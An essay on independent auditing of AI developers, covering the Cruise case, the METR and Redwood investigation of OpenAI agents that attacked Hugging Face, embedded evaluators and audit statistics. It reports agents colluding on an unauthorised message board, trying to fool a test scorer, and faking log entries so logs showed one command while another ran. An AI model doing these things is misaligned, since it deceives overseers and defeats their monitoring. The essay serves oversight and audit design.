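The regulators most needed to know about the dragging, because the robotaxi had done that itself, while another driver had caused the first impact. The company played them the video, which seemed sufficient because it showed everything, and a company that shows regulators its raw evidence does not feel as if it is hiding anything. But the regulators still had to find the dragging for themselves. In the same way, a company that sends its board committee all 400 logs has not told the committee about the 6 runs.

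Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgment and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not conclude that anyone had set out to deceive them. In November 2024 Cruise admitted, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, that it had filed a false crash report that left out the dragging. Readers may discount the law firm's more favourable conclusion because Cruise was its client. Its account of who knew what is harder to dismiss, because it embarrassed Cruise and was based on interviews with 88 people and more than 200,000 documents, including internal chat messages.

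A regulator could guard against a repeat by asking for one sentence, signed by a named executive, that states the worst thing the company knows about the incident.

### What an external evaluator needs

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence as two of the four conditions outsiders need to judge a frontier model. Their expertise should include an understanding of how evaluations go wrong, and they should not own shares in the company or depend on it for money. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), the other two conditions are enough access to see how the company trained its models and how its safeguards work, and freedom to publish.

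Outside evaluators need access to staff as well as records. The log of one run won't show that the team threw out 30 awkward runs the week before, but an engineer might tell an evaluator about them, especially if her manager is not in the room. In October 2026, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. It also asked for timely publication and openness about any limits on access.

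Anthropic's list does not include freedom over scope as a separate condition, although it matters as much as the others. As in an internal audit, an evaluator who is asked only about the logger may never examine the agent. Evaluators should be able to add questions based on the evidence they find, and to publish the questions the company refused.

The right to publish has been the hardest to negotiate. Reuters reported, in a story carried by NDTV, that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared for their trade secrets. This fear is reasonable because a fact about a model's design may be both commercially valuable and relevant to its risks. One workable compromise lets the company remove a sentence but allows the evaluator to tell readers whether the removal mattered. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*,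 a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with a statement of this kind. METR (2026) also published both its original and updated reviews of part of an Anthropic risk report, with an appendix on the differences, so readers can see how its view changed.

The remaining difficulty is payment. A fee that depended on a favourable result would be improper, but a fixed fee can have a similar effect if the company decides each year whether to rehire the evaluator. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, and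 concedes that there is no settled way to fund it. With so much money planned, a harsh report would put a large business relationship at risk.

### METR and Redwood at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine how the agents had behaved. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), was published on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's own. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the outside report is 91 pages long and OpenAI's is 37.

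The outsiders also found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents were mostly trying to learn how the test's scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many had tasks that were impossible as written.

Agents had worked out how to make the log show one command while the machine ran another, which matters to anyone who audits an AI agent by reading its logs. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained faked entries. The fakes that investigators found were small, obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. The hypothetical company's plan to compare the harness's log with a separate record of file openings would catch this if the agent cannot access the separate record.

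The investigation also improved because the investigators were open about its gaps. OpenAI first invited them in for two days and gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They noted in their drafts what was missing, and OpenAI had them back twice, for six days in all. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts. They checked for themselves how complete this set was by taking 100 random messages from the board and looking for the agents that had written them. They concluded that they had a little over 90 per cent of the relevant activity. Auditors with any level of technical skill can use the same method by picking events from one record and checking whether they appear in another.

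Wijk and colleagues are unusually frank about their terms, which they had agreed with OpenAI on July 29:

- There were seven questions, all about the models and their conduct. OpenAI had asked for one of them, on whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour.
- The period ran from June 26 to July 13, although nearly all the data came from July 7 or later.
- The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs were out of scope. So was the question of whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern.
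- OpenAI could remove any non-public information, but the investigators could describe the terms of their work and add a statement about the redactions.
- They took no fee. They did accept free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, to analyse the data.

These terms left out the questions that matter most for an internal audit. One team had seen agents on the internet in late May, a month before the review period began. The security alert of June 27 fell within that period, but the seven questions did not cover how staff responded to it. The report therefore cannot explain why the on-call staff let the run continue, and the public has only OpenAI's account of that decision. Even so, several of the nine researchers interviewed told the investigators that the models had been setting up improvised message boards since at least May, which the report mentions in a footnote. Interviews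 with staff can give an evaluator information that may be missing from the records she receives.

The investigators also could not question the research model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI had cut off access to it. There was too much text for them to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the analysis agents lied, but were not confident they would have noticed if the agents had.

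The investigators refused a fee, but their independence was still limited because METR needs good relations with AI companies to be allowed back. They knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting anyone in. They acknowledge that this affected some judgment calls in drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

Readers disagreed about whom to blame for the limits. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* criticises only OpenAI, and asks for the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which did not need Uber's consent to investigate the death of Elaine Herzberg. METR has also argued for wider investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, its proposal includes tracing misbehaviour to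 particular training runs and asking whether the planned repairs would work. METR accepts that this could take months and that a narrower first report gives the public some facts sooner. The August report is useful as a first report of that kind, as long as nobody treats it as an audit of how OpenAI handled the warnings.

### The embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic, and then OpenAI, promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Such evaluators can watch a model during training and hear about problems before they become incidents, instead of waiting to be invited in afterwards.

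Anthropic announced its first arrangement on October 15. Six METR staff have company computers, desks and access to internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, though it can require narrow redactions, and METR may state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Infobae reports that Anthropic compares the scheme to the resident examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison somewhat overstates the scheme's independence, because a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners.

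METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. Anthropic has three tiers of evaluator access, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation in the lowest tier, needs the company's approval before it publishes. A reader who sees that "independent evaluators" have reviewed a model therefore needs to know which tier they were in.

OpenAI named four assessors on November 16, and ITPro describes their tasks. METR will look at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo will ask whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect this. Transluce will examine the company's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will help analyse models during training. Goodfire's work may be valuable, but it is closer to consulting than to audit because it is mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

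The terms are more restrictive than the September promise suggested. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and that it chooses which staff Apollo may speak to. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement that METR's assessment will be less extensive than METR had proposed. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a visit of only six weeks.

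| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July and August | METR at Anthropic, from October | Apollo at OpenAI, announced in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Three people, six days | Six people with desks and company computers | Four months |
| Staff they can question | Nine researchers, on request | Employees may share information as they would with a colleague | Staff whom OpenAI has approved |
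| What the company can hold back | Any non-public information, from the published report | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Material that is infeasible to share, a security risk or intellectual property |

Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who approaches them and is not on the approved list, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An engineer with 6 suspicious runs would therefore have no confidential second way to report them through such an assessor, because the company would learn of her approach before the assessor learned about the runs. After the dismissals in October, she might well decide to keep quiet.

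Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Quinn Emanuel relied partly on internal chat to establish who at Cruise knew about the dragging. An assessor without access to chat sees what people were willing to put in a document.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors and welcomes the voluntary programme, but argues that it does not meet Sam Altman's pledge. That seems right, though the programme may still satisfy the White House Accord, which requires much less.

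### Measuring the audit itself

A board can test its own arrangements without waiting for outsiders by asking internal audit for a few numbers every quarter.

One measure is the time from the first observation of a problem until somebody with the authority to stop the work makes a decision. OpenAI took about 55 days to block ExploitGym after the observation in late May. The period should be measured from the time recorded in the log. If it is measured from when somebody files a report, a team can improve its figure by filing later. The committee should also see the slowest case, because an average can hide it. Nine decisions that took one day and one that took 55 average 6.4 days.

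Another measure is the share of findings that the company closed as tooling errors and later had to reopen. Suppose it closed 40 last year and reopened one. That low share is weak evidence of careful work, because a finding is unlikely to be reopened if nobody looks at it again. So an auditor picks 10 of the 40 at random and gives them to an engineer from another team. If the engineer finds that 3 were closed without a demonstrated tooling fault, the best estimate for all 40 is 12. With such a small sample, the true figure could be anywhere from about 3 to 26, which is a good reason to check more.

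The most informative measure comes from planting known problems and seeing how far they get. The monthly drill for the duty officer tests one step. A fuller version follows each planted problem all the way to the committee:

| Stage | Planted problems remaining |
|---|---|
| Put into logs and test results | 20 |
| Noticed by an engineer | 16 |
| Passed on by a team lead | 10 |
| Reached the committee | 5 |

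Here *d* is 80 per cent and *s* is 5 out of 16, or about 31 per cent, so a quarter of the problems reach the committee. If the committee heard of 3 real findings in the same period, there were probably about 12. The table also shows that engineers notice most of the problems, so more training for them would do little good. The directors should look at what happens to a finding after it reaches the team lead.

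The estimate of 12 is more likely to be too low than too high, because whoever plants the fake problems can plant only what she has thought of, and these will tend to be easier to spot than real problems. She should keep a sealed list of the fakes and reveal them before anybody delays a release or rewrites working code.

### Estimating what two reviews missed

Suppose an internal review of the file agent finds 12 problems, and an outside review finds 10. Six problems are on both lists. Together the reviews have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different problems, and the overlap gives a rough idea of how many neither review found.

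The outsiders found 6 of the 12 problems that the internal team knew about, or half. If they find half of all problems, then their 10 are half of the total, and the total is 20:

12 × 10 / 6 = 20

So both reviews probably missed about 4. Ecologists use the same reasoning to count fish. They catch some, mark them, release them, and count the marked fish in the next catch.

With numbers this small, a slight change in the overlap changes the estimate a lot. An overlap of 5 would have given 24 problems, and an overlap of 7 about 17. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether somebody counts "opens a temporary folder" and "opens a file outside the folder" as the same problem.

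The method also assumes that the problems one review finds are no more likely than the rest to be found by the other. This is rarely true, because both reviews tend to find the obvious problems and miss the obscure ones. Suppose there are 40 problems, 8 obvious and 32 obscure. The internal team finds 90 per cent of the obvious ones and 15 per cent of the obscure ones, or 12 in all. The outsiders find 80 per cent and 11 per cent, or about 10. About 6 problems, nearly all of them obvious, appear in both reviews, so the formula gives an estimated total of about 19. That estimate implies that the two reviews together missed only 3 or 4 problems, when they missed about 24.

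Reviewers may share blind spots because they trained in the same field, relied on the same faulty logger, or used the same AI model to summarise the transcripts. If outside reviewers work from records that the company selected, as METR and Redwood did at first, they are likely to miss what the company missed. Seeing the internal list before they start has the same effect, because they will try to confirm it.

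The estimate can also be too high. If the internal team examines only governance and the outsiders only test the model, they may find just one problem in common, and the formula will give a total of 120. The estimate is most useful when both reviews examine the same areas separately, and the directors should then treat it as a minimum. Knowing that there are probably at least 4 more problems to find is a better basis for a release decision than a list of 16 that looks complete.

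### Audit laws and who pays the auditor

California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain in their published frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to disclose how far those parties were involved before a release, but it does not require an outside audit. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual audits from 2030, but legislators removed this. Illinois, with SB 315, and California, with its 2026 laws on AI auditors, have since moved towards requiring audits by law. Older laws suggest that the effectiveness of such audits will depend heavily on who chooses and pays the auditor, and on whether anyone checks.

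New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. An employer that uses such a tool pays an independent auditor to compare how the tool treats applicants of different sexes and races, and must publish a summary. For the 2024 study *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues had student investigators check the websites of 391 employers, where they found 18 audit reports. The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their software meets its narrow definition of a hiring tool, and those that decide it doesn't have nothing to publish. An outsider therefore cannot tell a company with no such tool from one that is ignoring the law.

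The city depends largely on complaints to enforce the rule, and it received two in about two years. The state comptroller audited its enforcement in December 2025. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies, so the low number of reported problems did not mean that problems were rare.

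So few audits appeared under New York's law that they provide little evidence of whether paid auditors are honest. The best evidence comes from outside AI, from an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013. The factories had to have their pollution audited every year, and each one chose and paid its own auditor. These auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke. When the researchers had the emissions measured independently, the figure was 59 per cent.

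For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors by lot, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid the auditors for accuracy. Auditors became 80 per cent less likely to pass a plant that was over the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The researchers made the changes together, so nobody can be sure which mattered most. It is also much easier to repeat a measurement of smoke than one of an AI agent's conduct.

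The European Union's Digital Services Act deals with part of the problem. It requires the largest online platforms to pay for an independent audit every year, though each platform still picks its own auditor. The Act forbids fees that depend on the result, bars auditors from selling the platform related services for a year before and after the audit, and requires the platform to change auditors after ten years.

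An AI company's board committee could copy most of the Gujarat scheme without waiting for a law. It could choose the evaluator from a list that the executives do not control, and appoint her for three years at a fixed fee, so that she does not lose the contract over one harsh report. Each year it could pay somebody else to repeat a few of her tests, chosen at random after she submits her report.
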